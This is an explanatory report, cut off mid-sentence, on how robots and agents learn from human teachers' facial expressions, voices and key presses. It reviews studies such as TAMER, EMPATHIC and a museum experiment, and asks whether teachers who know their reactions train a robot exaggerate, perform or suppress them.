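# Spontaneous and deliberately performed social cues when people know their reactions train a robot

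## Spontaneous and deliberate cues, and what a teacher may know

Robots and software agents can learn a task from the reactions of a person who watches them. These reactions may be deliberate ratings, but they may also be facial expressions, gestures or tone of voice. Suppose a woman in a warehouse sees a robot arm drop a box and grimaces, without meaning to communicate anything. A camera records the grimace, and the robot's software treats it as negative feedback on how the arm gripped the box. Later an engineer explains this to her. When the next box falls, she may grimace as before, exaggerate the grimace so that the camera picks it up, or keep her face still because she dislikes the idea of a machine reading it. The software still receives video of her face, but her expression may no longer relate to her opinion of the grip in the way its designers assumed.

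The woman is the robot's teacher, whether or not she thinks of herself as one. Her evaluation is her judgement of how well the robot is doing, and her face may or may not show it.

### Learning from a key press, and then from a face

A key press is the simplest feedback to work with. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a teacher watches an agent act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent has no other measure of success. The software uses the key presses to fit a model of the teacher, a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the teacher will approve if the agent takes action a in situation s. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

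After each press the software compares the feedback it received, h, with the feedback it had predicted, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error. In its simplest form the rule is:

new Ĥ(s, a) = old Ĥ(s, a) + step size × (h − old Ĥ(s, a))

Suppose the arm can lift a box fast or slowly, and the model predicts approval of 0.2 for the fast lift and 0.1 for the slow one. The arm lifts fast and drops the box, and the teacher presses the disapproval key, which counts as −1. The prediction error is −1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the software lowers its prediction for the fast lift by 0.12, to 0.08. This is below the prediction for the slow lift, so the arm lifts slowly next time. Disapproval is enough to make the agent try something else, and for many tasks Knox and Stone found that they needed no separate mechanism for exploration.

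Two other details of TAMER matter when facial reactions replace key presses. People need time to react, so when actions follow one another quickly, TAMER spreads the credit for a key press over the last few actions, according to how likely each is to be the one the teacher was reacting to. TAMER learns nothing when the teacher doesn't press a key, because she may have stopped paying attention or may already be satisfied.

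Nine people trained agents to play Tetris in this way, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. They improved much faster at first than the other learning methods in Knox and Stone's comparison, although some of those methods cleared far more lines after thousands of games. In a later version, *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play a bowling game, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. A teacher therefore has to be able to judge the task but doesn't have to be good at it. Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied the method to a physical robot in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*.

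TAMER's weak point is that it depends on the teacher's patience. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that TAMER teachers press the keys often at the start and seldom later on. It is not obvious that facial expressions become less frequent in the same way. TAMER also doesn't require a keyboard, since Knox and Stone allowed for any signal that software can convert into a number for approval or disapproval.

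For facial reactions, a model called a decoder turns the recordings into an estimate of h. Typically one program tracks the movements of the facial muscles and head frame by frame, and another uses a few seconds of those movements to estimate the probability that the teacher has just seen something good or something bad. To fit the second program, designers need recordings already labeled with the right answer. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, paid viewers according to what an agent earned, so that the known value of each event could stand in for the viewer's evaluation. Li and colleagues filmed museum visitors who were training a game character with TAMER's keys, and labeled each facial expression with the key press that accompanied it. The payment method depends on viewers caring about the money. Key presses record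 what the teacher chose to report, which may not be everything she thought.

Facial reactions are also harder to interpret than key presses. Knox and Stone could instruct their trainers not to reward an action that they merely anticipated, but faces react early anyway. Cui and colleagues found that reactions tended to fall anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. When a trainer presses no key, there is plainly no message, but a face at rest might mean indifference, concentration or a wandering mind. A smile can go with satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. For reasons like these, *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023), a review of how people react to robot errors, advises researchers to treat facial behaviour as a correlate of failure, without trying to infer an inner meaning from it. That is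 sensible advice, but a correlation may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured, and those conditions include what the teacher knows about the decoder.

### Cues and signals

A spontaneous cue is a facial, vocal or bodily reaction that the teacher produces without aiming to inform or influence the learner. A deliberate cue is the same kind of behaviour produced as a message to the learner. The first grimace in the warehouse was spontaneous, and a grimace that the woman aims at the camera is deliberate, even if the two look identical on video. Cui and colleagues make much the same distinction between "implicit" and "explicit" feedback. TAMER's key presses are all explicit, since Knox and Stone describe their system as modelling the trainer's intentional reinforcement.

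Biologists who study animal communication draw a related distinction between cues and signals. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Summary* for a textbook on the subject describes a cue as something an animal gives off inadvertently, or as a by-product of doing something else, which other animals can use because it correlates with a condition they care about. For example, a mouse walking through dry leaves makes a rustle that helps an owl find it. A signal exists because of its effect on a receiver. A frog's call can indicate the caller's species and body size to other frogs, and the frog would not be calling if no frog ever responded. In this vocabulary, a deliberate cue is a signal. Robotics researchers use "social cue" more loosely, for any behaviour that an observer might learn from, and this report follows their usage.

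The biological account also describes how cues turn into signals, starting with an animal that already watches another for an informative movement. If the watched animal happens to make the movement slightly larger and both animals gain, the movement grows over generations and the watcher becomes more sensitive to it. The warehouse also has a movement and a machine that monitors it, but the teacher can make the movement larger in an afternoon, and can do so because somebody told her about the machine.

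The parallel has limits, because biologists define a signal by why the behaviour exists, and that does not require the sender to intend anything. A person may smile without planning to and still be doing something that humans evolved to do in front of other humans. A spontaneous expression is therefore not always a cue in the biologist's sense, and much of the dispute over teachers' faces is about how often it is not.

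The biologists' account of honesty also applies here with a qualification. Something has to keep a signal honest, such as a burden too great for a cheat to bear, when sender and receiver have conflicting interests, but not when their interests hardly conflict. Even a teacher who wants her robot to succeed, and so seems to have little conflict with it, may show it something other than her evaluation if she believes it will learn faster that way.

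### What the teacher knows

"The teacher knew" can mean several things. It helps to separate five levels:

1. Nobody records the teacher. She reacts as she would to a vacuum robot that has wedged itself under the sofa.
2. The teacher knows that a camera is recording her for research, and no more than that. Cui and colleagues kept their paid participants at this level, with the explanation that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes".
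3. The teacher knows that her reactions train the agent, but nobody has asked her to do anything about it.
4. Someone has asked the teacher to use her face or voice as feedback.
5. The teacher sees the agent change its behaviour in response to her cues.

Levels 2 and 3 are forms of disclosure, the first about the recording and the second about its use. Level 4 is instruction, which goes further by giving the teacher a task. Level 5 is a closed loop.

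Each step adds a different influence. Between levels 1 and 2, the teacher gains an audience, if only a future one, and people may change their expressions merely because someone might see them, which psychologists call an audience effect. Between levels 2 and 3, her expressions begin to affect the robot. Between levels 3 and 4, she takes on an obligation, and probably some idea of what a proper "good" face and "bad" face look like. A closed loop also gives her practice. If a broad frown stops the arm and a slight one does not, she will probably soon frown broadly, whatever she has been told.

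The closed loop is also not strictly the top level, because a teacher who has been told nothing can notice that the arm stops whenever she frowns and draw her own conclusion. Keeping quiet therefore does not guarantee that she stays at level 2. Comparisons with level 1 are difficult too, because they require either a hidden camera or an observer whom the teacher does not notice.

Isolating the effect of one step requires changing that step while holding the others fixed, but published studies often change several together. Li and colleagues told some groups of visitors that their facial expressions would help train the agent, and also instructed them to make expressions that matched their key presses, so any difference from the other groups could come from the knowledge, the instruction or both. Cui and colleagues moved from recorded sessions to a live trial in which the agent adapted to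 people's faces, but the live participants were also unpaid, were friends of the researchers and had not practised the task.

### Three ways a reaction can change

Teachers who know that their reactions train the robot might exaggerate them, use them strategically or suppress them. Different observations would reveal each of these changes.

Exaggeration means that the teacher shows the same evaluation more strongly or more often. For example, the bad grip still gets a frown, but the frown is bigger. A researcher can look for exaggeration by comparing the size of facial movements at events that teachers evaluate alike. Li and colleagues, for instance, measured how much tracked points on the face moved in the two seconds around each key press. A teacher with more at stake may also feel more, so larger movement alone doesn't prove exaggeration.

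A teacher uses an expression strategically when she chooses it for the effect she expects it to have on the learner, so it may differ from her evaluation. For example, she might beam at a grip she thinks mediocre because she wants the arm to keep trying similar grips. Evidence of strategic use would be a gap between her expression and a private rating that the learner never receives, particularly a gap that shifts with the learner's progress. Teachers can use key presses strategically too. Knox and Stone suggested to their Tetris trainers that, if a move they wanted was not appearing, they should give more negative and less positive feedback until it did, and then reward it heavily. The private rating has to be made at the same moment as the expression because a teacher's standards can change. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves, so a teacher who frowns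 at a grip she smiled at yesterday may be reporting her evaluation honestly.

Suppression means that the teacher shows less of a reaction than she otherwise would, although her evaluation has not changed. A less expressive face suggests suppression if she still privately rates the events as clearly good or bad. Without these ratings, a researcher cannot tell a teacher who is hiding her reaction from one who is bored.

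The distinction matters in practice because the changes affect a decoder differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that good and bad events are equally common, and that teachers who don't know their reactions train the robot frown at 60% of bad events and 10% of good ones. A frown then points to a bad event with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If exaggeration raises the 60% to 90% and leaves the 10% unchanged, the probability rises to 90%, which makes decoding easier. If teachers instead start to frown at 40% of good events, hoping to push the robot to do better still, the probability falls to 60%. If suppression halves both original rates, each frown is still 86% reliable, but the robot sees half as many. A decoder fitted before the change would treat every frown as 86% reliable in all three cases. Designers could refit it if they had new recordings with each event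 correctly labeled as good or bad.

There are three competing positions on how knowing that her reactions train a robot affects a teacher's expressions, and on what designers should do about it. The first is that designers should leave teachers uninstructed, because unprompted reactions take no effort and may reveal an evaluation the teacher would not report. The second is that designers should ask teachers to perform, because deliberate expressions are larger and easier to decode. The third is that people always address their expressions to an audience, real or imagined, so telling a teacher about the robot gives her a new audience but does not turn genuine expressions into acted ones.

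## The case for leaving teachers uninstructed

Designers who prefer to leave teachers uninstructed want reactions that people would have even if the robot had no learning software, such as a warehouse worker's grimace before an engineer has explained the camera to her. These reactions take no time from people's own work. Cui and colleagues base their case on them. People already scowl at robot vacuums and scold automatic doors, so a machine that can interpret such reactions gets feedback without extra effort from them. Cui and colleagues do expect unprompted reactions to be less informative per minute than deliberate teaching, and harder to interpret.

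People tend to give less deliberate feedback over time, though, as they did with TAMER's key presses, and a teacher with something else to do may give hardly any. Kate Candon, a Yale doctoral student who works on human-robot interaction, describes an example in Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025). She had people play a version of Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot and gave them a way to tell it whether it was helping. They gave little feedback because they were busy with the game. Candon then had the robot remind them, using either "we" or "I" in its appeal. The "we" version made players feel better about the feedback they gave, but they didn't give more of it.

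Unprompted reactions are not always an honest guide to what people feel. People laugh when they are annoyed, and some faces hardly move. But a person who isn't addressing the robot isn't choosing her expressions for their effect on it. Her quirks therefore don't depend on how far the robot's training has got, and a decoder fitted to recordings of her can allow for them. If she laughs at most dropped boxes and at little else, a laugh is good evidence of a dropped box, whatever she feels. Once she starts smiling to encourage a struggling robot, the meaning of her smile depends on her teaching plan, which will change as the robot improves. The advantage of unprompted reactions is a matter of degree, since Cui and colleagues accept that reactions may also shift as people come to expect more of an agent.

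### The EMPATHIC experiments

Cui and colleagues proposed EMPATHIC, a framework that was, to their knowledge, the first attempt to learn from people who had not been told to teach or react. Seventeen participants, mostly computer science students, each sat in an isolated room and watched three episodes of a simulated taxi driving around a small grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car.

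The researchers tried to make participants care about how the taxi performed. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each episode, and then gained or lost chips according to its score. At the end they exchanged the chips for a gift card. They also had a practice drive beforehand and chose their vehicle's appearance. The taxi drove badly by design. It switched at random among three plans, only one of which aimed to collect passengers, and it sometimes changed plan halfway because the researchers thought surprises would provoke reactions.

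The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions for research, and debriefed everyone at the end. Participants could not have discovered by trying different expressions that a machine would learn from the video, because the taxi was not learning during these sessions and did not respond to their reactions.

Before relying on a decoder, the six researchers tried to do its job themselves. Each watched part of one episode from every participant, with the objects hidden behind coloured masks, and tried to tell from the participant's face which of the three objects was worth most and which least. They scored the guesses with Kendall's tau, which compares a guessed ranking with the true one pair by pair:

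τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guessing averages 0. The six researchers averaged 0.569, 0.294, 0.255, 0.216, 0.098 and −0.176, for an overall mean of 0.209. This mean corresponds to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the best researcher, who ordered about 78% of pairs correctly, did significantly better than chance after a correction for testing six people. Cui and colleagues take this person's success as a sign that the faces held enough information and that people vary in their ability to use it. One success in six is weak evidence, but the decoder provided a second test.

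The decoder, a neural network, estimated the probability that the participant had just seen a +6, a −1 or a −5 event. It received no information about the game, so that designers could reuse it for other tasks. To rank the objects, the software first treated all six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three objects as equally likely. After each event, it multiplied each assignment's probability by the decoder's estimate for the reward implied by that assignment, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

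Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the decoder assigns probabilities of 20% to +6, 30% to −1 and 50% to −5 (these figures are invented). Each of the two assignments in which hitting a parked car loses 5 points rises in probability from one in six to one in four, and each of the two in which it earns 6 points falls to one in ten. One facial reaction changes the estimates only a little, but weak evidence can add up over the many events in an episode.

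The resulting rankings beat random guessing on episodes held back from training (p = 0.0024, where p is the probability of doing at least this well by luck). A version trained without the researchers' notes on participants' gestures also beat random guessing (p = 0.0207). The held-back episodes came from the same 17 people as the training episodes, so this test did not show that the decoder would work on new people.

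Facial reactions also gave less information than key presses can. Participants' gestures followed much the same pattern around 1-point and 5-point losses, so it is hard to tell a small mishap from a serious one. The decoder also worked only for events that changed the score. When Cui and colleagues trained networks to judge from the face whether each move was good, the networks did no better than predicting the average every time. The researchers suspect that the labels were at fault, because almost identical stretches of video often had different ones. Still, a TAMER trainer can approve or disapprove of any move, and the experiment did not recover that kind of judgement from uninstructed faces.

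### The live test and the sorting robot

All of these results came from recordings. To test whether an agent could learn from faces in real time, Cui and colleagues ran ten more people through one live episode each. The taxi updated its estimates from the viewer's face and changed its driving to match. In nine of the ten episodes, it earned more than a randomly driven taxi would have. In seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to assignments that lead to the best driving, but in only three had it largely settled on assignments that rank passengers first.

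These ten people were the researchers' unpaid friends, and Cui and colleagues suspect that the lack of payment and practice made the results worse. They do not report what they told the friends about the recording or the taxi's ability to learn. If the rest of the procedure was unchanged, the friends heard the same sentence about research purposes as everyone else. But they may well have known what the team was working on, and because the taxi did respond to faces this time, an attentive viewer could have noticed. It is therefore hardest to say what the teachers knew in the one trial where an agent learned from live reactions.

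Fourteen of the original participants also watched a physical robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 for every can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for every wrong item. The researchers used the decoder they had trained on the taxi to score how positive each face looked, then averaged the scores over each of eight arm movements and over all the viewers. Ranking the movements by score gave fairly similar results to ranking them by earnings (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). Reactions to a cartoon taxi and to a real arm evidently have something in common, so a decoder trained once might be usable more widely. But this decoder had already been trained on these viewers' faces, and averaging over many viewers removed noise that would remain with a single teacher.

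### Smiles, and a warning about people who know

Smiles made up a large share of the gestures that Cui and colleagues counted in the taxi videos, but they were not strongly associated with either good or bad events. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, typically about a second and a half later. Several earlier studies had assumed that a smile should always count as approval. The researchers acknowledge that their finding about smiles may be specific to their task, though it agrees with other work on what smiles mean. It implies that designers who leave teachers uninstructed cannot specify in advance what each expression means and have to learn it from recordings. If a teacher agreed to smile at good moves, designers could count her smiles as approval, but those smiles would be deliberate cues.

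Cui and colleagues also warn that their method could go wrong when people know the system adapts to them, because such people "may intentionally change their behavior to manipulate the agent". Their example is a hospital robot learning to get through busy corridors without disrupting anyone, where one person's manipulation could harm others. They did not test this prediction, and it doesn't cover the milder case of a well-meaning teacher who frowns harder to make sure the robot notices.

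If the prediction is right, though, the whole approach has a problem, because someone who lives with a responsive robot for months has plenty of time to notice that frowning changes what it does. Not telling people about the decoder may keep their reactions spontaneous through a half-hour experiment, but it might not do so in a home, even leaving aside whether they would have to consent to the recording.

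### Teachers who are not really trying

Another defence of leaving teachers uninstructed is that the decoder can learn what their faces mean without being told. Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah's (2017) master's thesis, *Beyond Clever Hans: Learning From People Without Their Really Trying*, takes a horse as its model. Clever Hans belonged to a German mathematics teacher and seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was right only when the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see the questioner. The questioner's face and posture tensed as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when they reached it. Hans had learned to stop then because his owner rewarded correct answers. The questioners gave the cue unintentionally, and nobody had told Hans what it meant.

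The thesis applies the same idea to a simulated gripper, which has to choose a suitable grip for each object. The gripper's software has no information about the object and works only from the positions of 23 points on the user's face. The user presses a button when the gripper does something wrong, which costs it a point and sends it back to the start. From these presses the software learns a value v for each facial configuration, which is a forecast of the points to come. After every step it computes an error,

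δ = R + γ × v(next face) − v(current face),

where R is the reward just received and γ says how much later rewards count. It then adjusts v(current face) by a fraction of δ. If a tight mouth usually comes just before a button press, the tight mouth itself comes to forecast a loss, and the software can learn to change the grip before the user reaches for the button.

Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah argues that people don't have to "translate or exaggerate their non-verbal cues" because the software learns the meaning of each user's expressions from that user. A faint reaction is enough if it is consistent and the camera can detect it. This is an advantage over systems with a fixed table of expressions, which require every user to learn the table.

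The experiments support the paper's method better than its subtitle. In one, the gripper was given a new object in each of 15 rounds. The face-reading version finished in fewer steps than a version that tracked objects and grips and learned only from button presses. This was true with one experienced user (p = 0.005) and with five newcomers (p = 0.02). The button-only version was at a disadvantage because nothing it learned about one object helped with the next. The users' job was to correct the gripper, and they had a button for it, so they knew they were training something, though not which version they were using at any moment. The gripper also acted about three times a second, so they could quickly find out which expressions it responded to.

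Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had asked the user in *Face valuing*, an earlier paper on the same task, to be "as expressive as possible". The thesis identifies its five newcomers by their inexperience, not by what they were told to do. Its results show that software can learn from scratch what one person's cues mean, but they are weak evidence that people produced those cues without trying.

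An online study by Candon came closer to ordinary unprompted behaviour. She told Robohub that people played Space Invaders with an artificial partner while her team recorded their faces. The team could use players' facial reactions, gaze and head direction to predict fairly well which of the partner's behaviours each player preferred. Candon does not say in the interview what the players knew about the purpose of the recording, but because they were playing, they had less attention to spare for the camera than someone who only watches.

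The players' attention to the game also caused the main problem, which was that some of their biggest reactions had nothing to do with the partner. One player looked so confused and upset that anyone would have taken it for criticism of the partner, but she had just lost a life for the first time. A decoder that received only her face would have made the same mistake. Spontaneous reactions aren't addressed to the robot, so they may not be about it either. Candon concluded that learning from such reactions alone was too hard, and she now combines them with explicit feedback.

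### When the face shows nothing

Critics of this approach can also object that uninstructed people often show very little. As a rough measure, in a corpus of 201 videos from human-robot interaction experiments, all containing situations in which something went wrong, participants showed a visible or audible social signal in 49.3% of the error situations. They reacted more often when the robot broke a social norm than when it had a technical failure. They took 1.64 seconds on average to react, and 4.39 seconds when the robot made a mistake partway through a task. A robot that relied on such reactions would get no feedback on about half of its errors, and it would get feedback least often on technical failures, which engineers might most want to correct.

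Missing half the errors might be tolerable if the misses were random. A robot that made the same mistake three times would then have about an 87% chance of provoking at least one reaction (1 − 0.507³). But some people probably never react, and some mistakes probably bother nobody, in which case repetition helps much less. The corpus also doesn't establish whether the people who showed no reaction had noticed an error.

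In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) addressed that gap by recording people's evaluations of a robot separately from their facial reactions. Forty people at Ghent University each had six conversations about cooking recipes with Furhat, a robot with a humanlike face. The robot followed a script that made it interrupt, say too much, say too little or make irrelevant comments. After replying to each of the robot's utterances, participants pressed a button to indicate whether it had been a mistake. The researchers cut the video into 2,600 exchanges, of which participants had marked 27.2% as mistakes.

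Janssens and colleagues trained a range of decoders on these exchanges, and none beat chance. The best had an AUC of 0.48. AUC is the probability that a decoder scores a randomly chosen mistake higher than a randomly chosen exchange without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same design reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking plainly confused, so it could detect visible confusion. Janssens and colleagues then showed 20 of the exchanges, without sound, to 17 human raters. The raters were right 56% of the time on average, and the best scored 70%. Answering "no mistake" every time would also have scored 70%, because only 6 of the 20 exchanges contained one. The raters agreed with each other no more than would be expected by chance.

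This is the strongest evidence against relying on uninstructed teachers. People formed a negative evaluation and reported it with a button seconds later, but gave little sign of it that software or other people could detect. The study may overstate the problem, as Janssens and colleagues recognise. They ask whether having the button made people less inclined to show displeasure, and whether the robot's failure to respond to their reactions discouraged them. The participants also probably expected mistakes, which had no consequences for them. The raters heard neither side of the conversation, and a sigh or a puzzled "sorry?" might have helped them considerably.

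Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, got better results from people who only watched. Participants saw 30 short videos, ten of a robot failing, ten of a person failing and ten in which nothing went wrong. With data from 25 of the viewers, the best decoder distinguished reactions to failure from neutral viewing with 65.8% accuracy on people it had not trained on. A decoder that always answered "neutral" would have scored about 58%, the share of video frames in that category. Training on 5% of a viewer's own data raised accuracy on the rest to 84.7%. The increase suggests that people react in their own ways, which fits Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah's argument for learning each user's code separately. However, the 84.7% may be too high, because the researchers selected the 5% at random and moments from a single reaction could end up in both the training and test data.

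These viewers knew they were on camera. They wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin, and before the videos started they spent about five minutes copying facial expressions and head movements from a screen. But they were not teachers, because their reactions could not change what happened in a finished video.

None of these studies compared people who knew that a machine was learning from their reactions with people who did not. We therefore cannot conclude from the taxi decoder's success that telling the participants would have spoiled their expressions, or from the blank faces in Ghent that telling those participants would have made them more expressive. The experiments differed in too many other ways. The taxi's passengers were worth real money to the people watching, while listeners lost nothing when a robot rambled about a recipe. That difference alone might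 explain why only the taxi decoder found useful information in people's faces.

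## The case for asking teachers to perform

A designer who needs facial feedback could respond to the blank faces in Ghent by asking participants to make deliberate expressions. If each participant had agreed to frown at the robot's mistakes, the decoders and the human raters would probably have had more information to use.

Designers who ask teachers to perform expect several advantages. A teacher who agrees to smile at good moves and frown at bad ones settles what her expressions mean before training starts. She can also wait for the robot to finish one movement and respond before it begins the next. A warehouse worker may feel nothing when the arm grips a box slightly off-centre, but she can still frown at it if she has been asked to. A teacher who is performing also has a reason to keep unrelated feelings off her face, unlike the Space Invaders player whose dismay at losing a life looked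 like criticism of her partner.

Asking teachers to perform also tells them from the start what their reactions are for, so there is no worry that the reactions will change when they find out.

The best argument for asking teachers to perform is that some of them have no hand free, such as the users of prosthetic arms whom Veeriah and colleagues had in mind, or a warehouse worker carrying a box. Performing takes effort, so a teacher with a free hand might as well press a button, which no decoder can misread. For the others, a performed expression is worth having if a decoder can read it nearly as well as a key press, and if making faces doesn't distract the teacher from judging the robot.

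### Systems built on deliberate cues

An early version of the idea, in Broekens's *Affect and Learning* (2007), was modelled on parenting. A human observer watched a simulated robot and approved or disapproved of its actions by making emotional expressions at a camera. The software classed each expression as positive or negative and added the result to the rewards the robot already received from its task, which helped the robot learn the task faster. The software needed nine stickers to track the observer's face, and Li and colleagues point out that it assigned each kind of expression a fixed value.

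In 2007, Kim and Scassellati did something similar with the voice in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*. Their humanoid robot, Nico, had learned to wave, and it refined the wave using the prosody (melody, rhythm and loudness) of a person's speech. A teacher could therefore praise a wave without Nico having to understand any words.

Veeriah and colleagues gave their teacher the most detailed directions. They asked for expressions that were "simple, repeatable, and minutely distinguishable", and for a button press whenever the simulated gripper did something wrong. In the hardest version of the task, with a new object in each of 15 rounds, the teacher pressed the button about 137 times on average with the face-reading software and about 624 times with software that learned only from the button. The face-reading software had learned, without being programmed to, to try one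 grip after another until the teacher made an approving face, and only then to move towards the object.

This illustrates well what a cooperative performer and an adaptive decoder can achieve together, but the evidence comes from one well-trained user. In the easiest settings, with only two grips to choose from, the button-only software did better. Veeriah and colleagues also never had the same user sit naturally for comparison, so the saving shows that the face was useful but not how much the performance contributed.

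In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used a person's facial expressions to help a small robot car through a physical maze. A classifier sorted each expression into one of eight categories. The software counted a happy face as +1 and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one as −1. The classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. *DQN-TAMER* reports that the car still learned efficiently, but gives no figures for its progress.

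It isn't clear that the car's teacher was performing. Arakawa and colleagues call the expressions natural reactions and do not report what they told the teacher. But their fixed rule works best with a teacher who performs, because one who spontaneously smiled in frustration would have rewarded the car for its mistakes.

The car could also tolerate misread faces because it had a second source of information. At each step it chose the action a with the highest value of

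α_q × Q̂(s, a) + α_h × Ĥ(s, a),

where Ĥ is the teacher's predicted approval, as in TAMER, and Q̂ is the reward that the software expects from the maze itself. The two α's are weights. The software multiplied α_h by 0.9999 at every step, so the teacher's influence gradually faded and the maze's own rewards could correct whatever she had got wrong. A robot that has no measure of success apart from its teacher lacks this protection, and needs clearer feedback from her.

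Most of the experiments in *DQN-TAMER* used simulated teachers, and their results provide some support for the argument about timing. When feedback arrived immediately, an agent that simply added it to the maze's rewards learned faster than an agent without a teacher. When feedback arrived up to two steps late, that advantage disappeared. More frequent feedback also sped up learning. Prompt, frequent reactions are therefore valuable, but experiments with simulated teachers cannot show that people react more promptly when asked to perform.

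Teachers may not need to be asked to perform vocal cues. Tsui, Scassellati and colleagues (2009), in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, observed people talking to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. They spoke without a script and used an intensely emotional tone unprompted. They gave directions before the dinosaur acted, guidance as it showed what it was about to do, and feedback afterwards. People evidently start to address a pupil when they have one in front of them, so whether their cues are spontaneous or deliberate is partly up to them. The tone of their feedback also varied with how well the dinosaur had done so far, so even a deliberate cue may not keep the same meaning throughout a lesson.

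According to Broekens (2011), one unsolved problem in this kind of learning is recognising which of a person's actions are feedback. Deliberate cues should make that easier. Testing this requires comparing teachers who were asked to perform with teachers who weren't, as Li and colleagues did in their museum experiment.

### The experiment at the museum

In the experiment, 561 visitors to NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam, trained a character to play Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. The visitors were aged 6 to 72. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), an early report on the experiment, states that 352 of them were children. They took part in groups of up to four, usually families or friends. Each visitor sat at a separate table, facing away from the others, and trained a character for up to 15 minutes while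 a camera on the screen filmed their face. All the visitors, or their parents, had consented to the recording. They had no time to practise because the researchers worried that people would get tired of making faces.

Everyone trained the character with TAMER's two keys. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train it, with happy expressions counting as reward and sad ones as punishment, and asked them to make the matching expression whenever they pressed a key. In fact, the character learned only from the key presses, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum.

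The experiment also varied competition by showing some visitors a leaderboard with the first names, scores and ranks of everyone in their group, while others saw only their own character's scores. The researchers removed 63 people from the analysis, mostly because they had misunderstood the instructions, pressed the keys at random or interrupted their relatives. Of the remaining 498, 109 had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 100 had only the instruction, 135 had only the leaderboard and 154 had both.

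Li and colleagues had no group that was told only that their faces would train the character, so the experiment cannot show how that knowledge alone affects expression. It may already make people more expressive, in which case the request added little. Or people may become self-conscious and stiffen, and the request had to overcome that reluctance before it could produce any gain.

### More movement around the mouth

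To measure expressiveness, Li and colleagues used software that tracked 512 points on each face. They corrected for the position, angle and size of the head, then calculated how much each point's position varied from one second before a key press to one second after it, and averaged the results for each visitor. They left out 31 people whose faces the software could not track properly, for reasons such as talking or chewing gum.

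Among visitors without a leaderboard, those who received the instruction moved the mouth region more than those who did not. Among visitors with a leaderboard, the instructed ones moved the mouth, upper cheeks and forehead more. Li and colleagues conclude that instructed trainers exaggerate their expressions. Competition increased movement over almost the whole face. Visitors who had only the leaderboard moved more around the eyebrows than those who had only the instruction, and there was little significant difference elsewhere.

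The statistics behind these findings have several weaknesses. Li and colleagues tested each landmark twice, once for sideways movement and once for vertical movement, and combined the two p values with the formula

p_c = √(p_x² + p_y²).

They called a landmark significant if p_c was below 0.05. This way of combining tests is unusual, but it is stricter than a 5% false-positive rate. If sideways and vertical movement were unrelated, chance would produce a significant landmark about 0.2% of the time (π/4 × 0.05²). If the two tests always gave the same p value, the figure would be about 3.5%.

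A bigger problem is the number of tests. Li and colleagues made six comparisons between groups across 512 landmarks and report no correction for this. Neighbouring landmarks move together, so a chance difference would cover a whole patch of the face and look like a real effect on the mouth or the cheek. The researchers also chose the two-second window partly because the differences between groups were largest at that length, which makes the differences look stronger than they would in a window fixed beforehand. The tests also treat all visitors as independent, although many of them were relatives training in the same room.

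Even so, the effect on the mouth is probably real. It appeared in two comparisons involving four separate sets of people, and the mouth is where you would expect a deliberate happy or sad face to show. The size of the effect is less clear, because Li and colleagues show which landmarks differed significantly but not how much further they moved. The measure also can't distinguish bigger smiles from more frequent ones, so instructed visitors may have added smiles at moments when they would otherwise have shown nothing, rather than exaggerating their expressions.

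### How well the decoder read the faces

Larger movements help a robot only if they make the teacher's feedback easier to decode. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to classify each key press as approval or disapproval from the two seconds of video around it. The dataset had about 107,000 approving and 100,000 disapproving presses. The researchers always tested the network on people whose videos were not used in training, which is a harder test than the main one for the taxi decoder. The table shows the share of key presses it classified correctly.

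| Group | People | Approving presses | Disapproving presses | All presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 109 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Instruction only | 100 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Competition only | 135 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Both | 154 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The groups used the approval and disapproval keys in different proportions, which can distort accuracy measured across all presses. Li and colleagues compared the decoder with random guesses matched to how often people pressed each key, and the scores of those guesses imply that about 58% of the presses in the instruction-only group were disapproving. A decoder that always answered "disapproval" would have scored 0.58 in that group without using any facial data. Averaging the accuracies for approving and disapproving presses removes this advantage, and the groups still rank in the same order, at roughly 0.66, 0.69, 0.73 and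 0.77.

A gain of four or five percentage points sounds small, but it can save a robot a lot of feedback. Suppose the decoder is right with probability a, and the robot counts each reaction as +1 or −1. A good action then receives 2a − 1 on average, because the errors cancel some of the correct readings. For that average to stand two standard errors above zero, which is a common threshold for being fairly confident, the robot needs about

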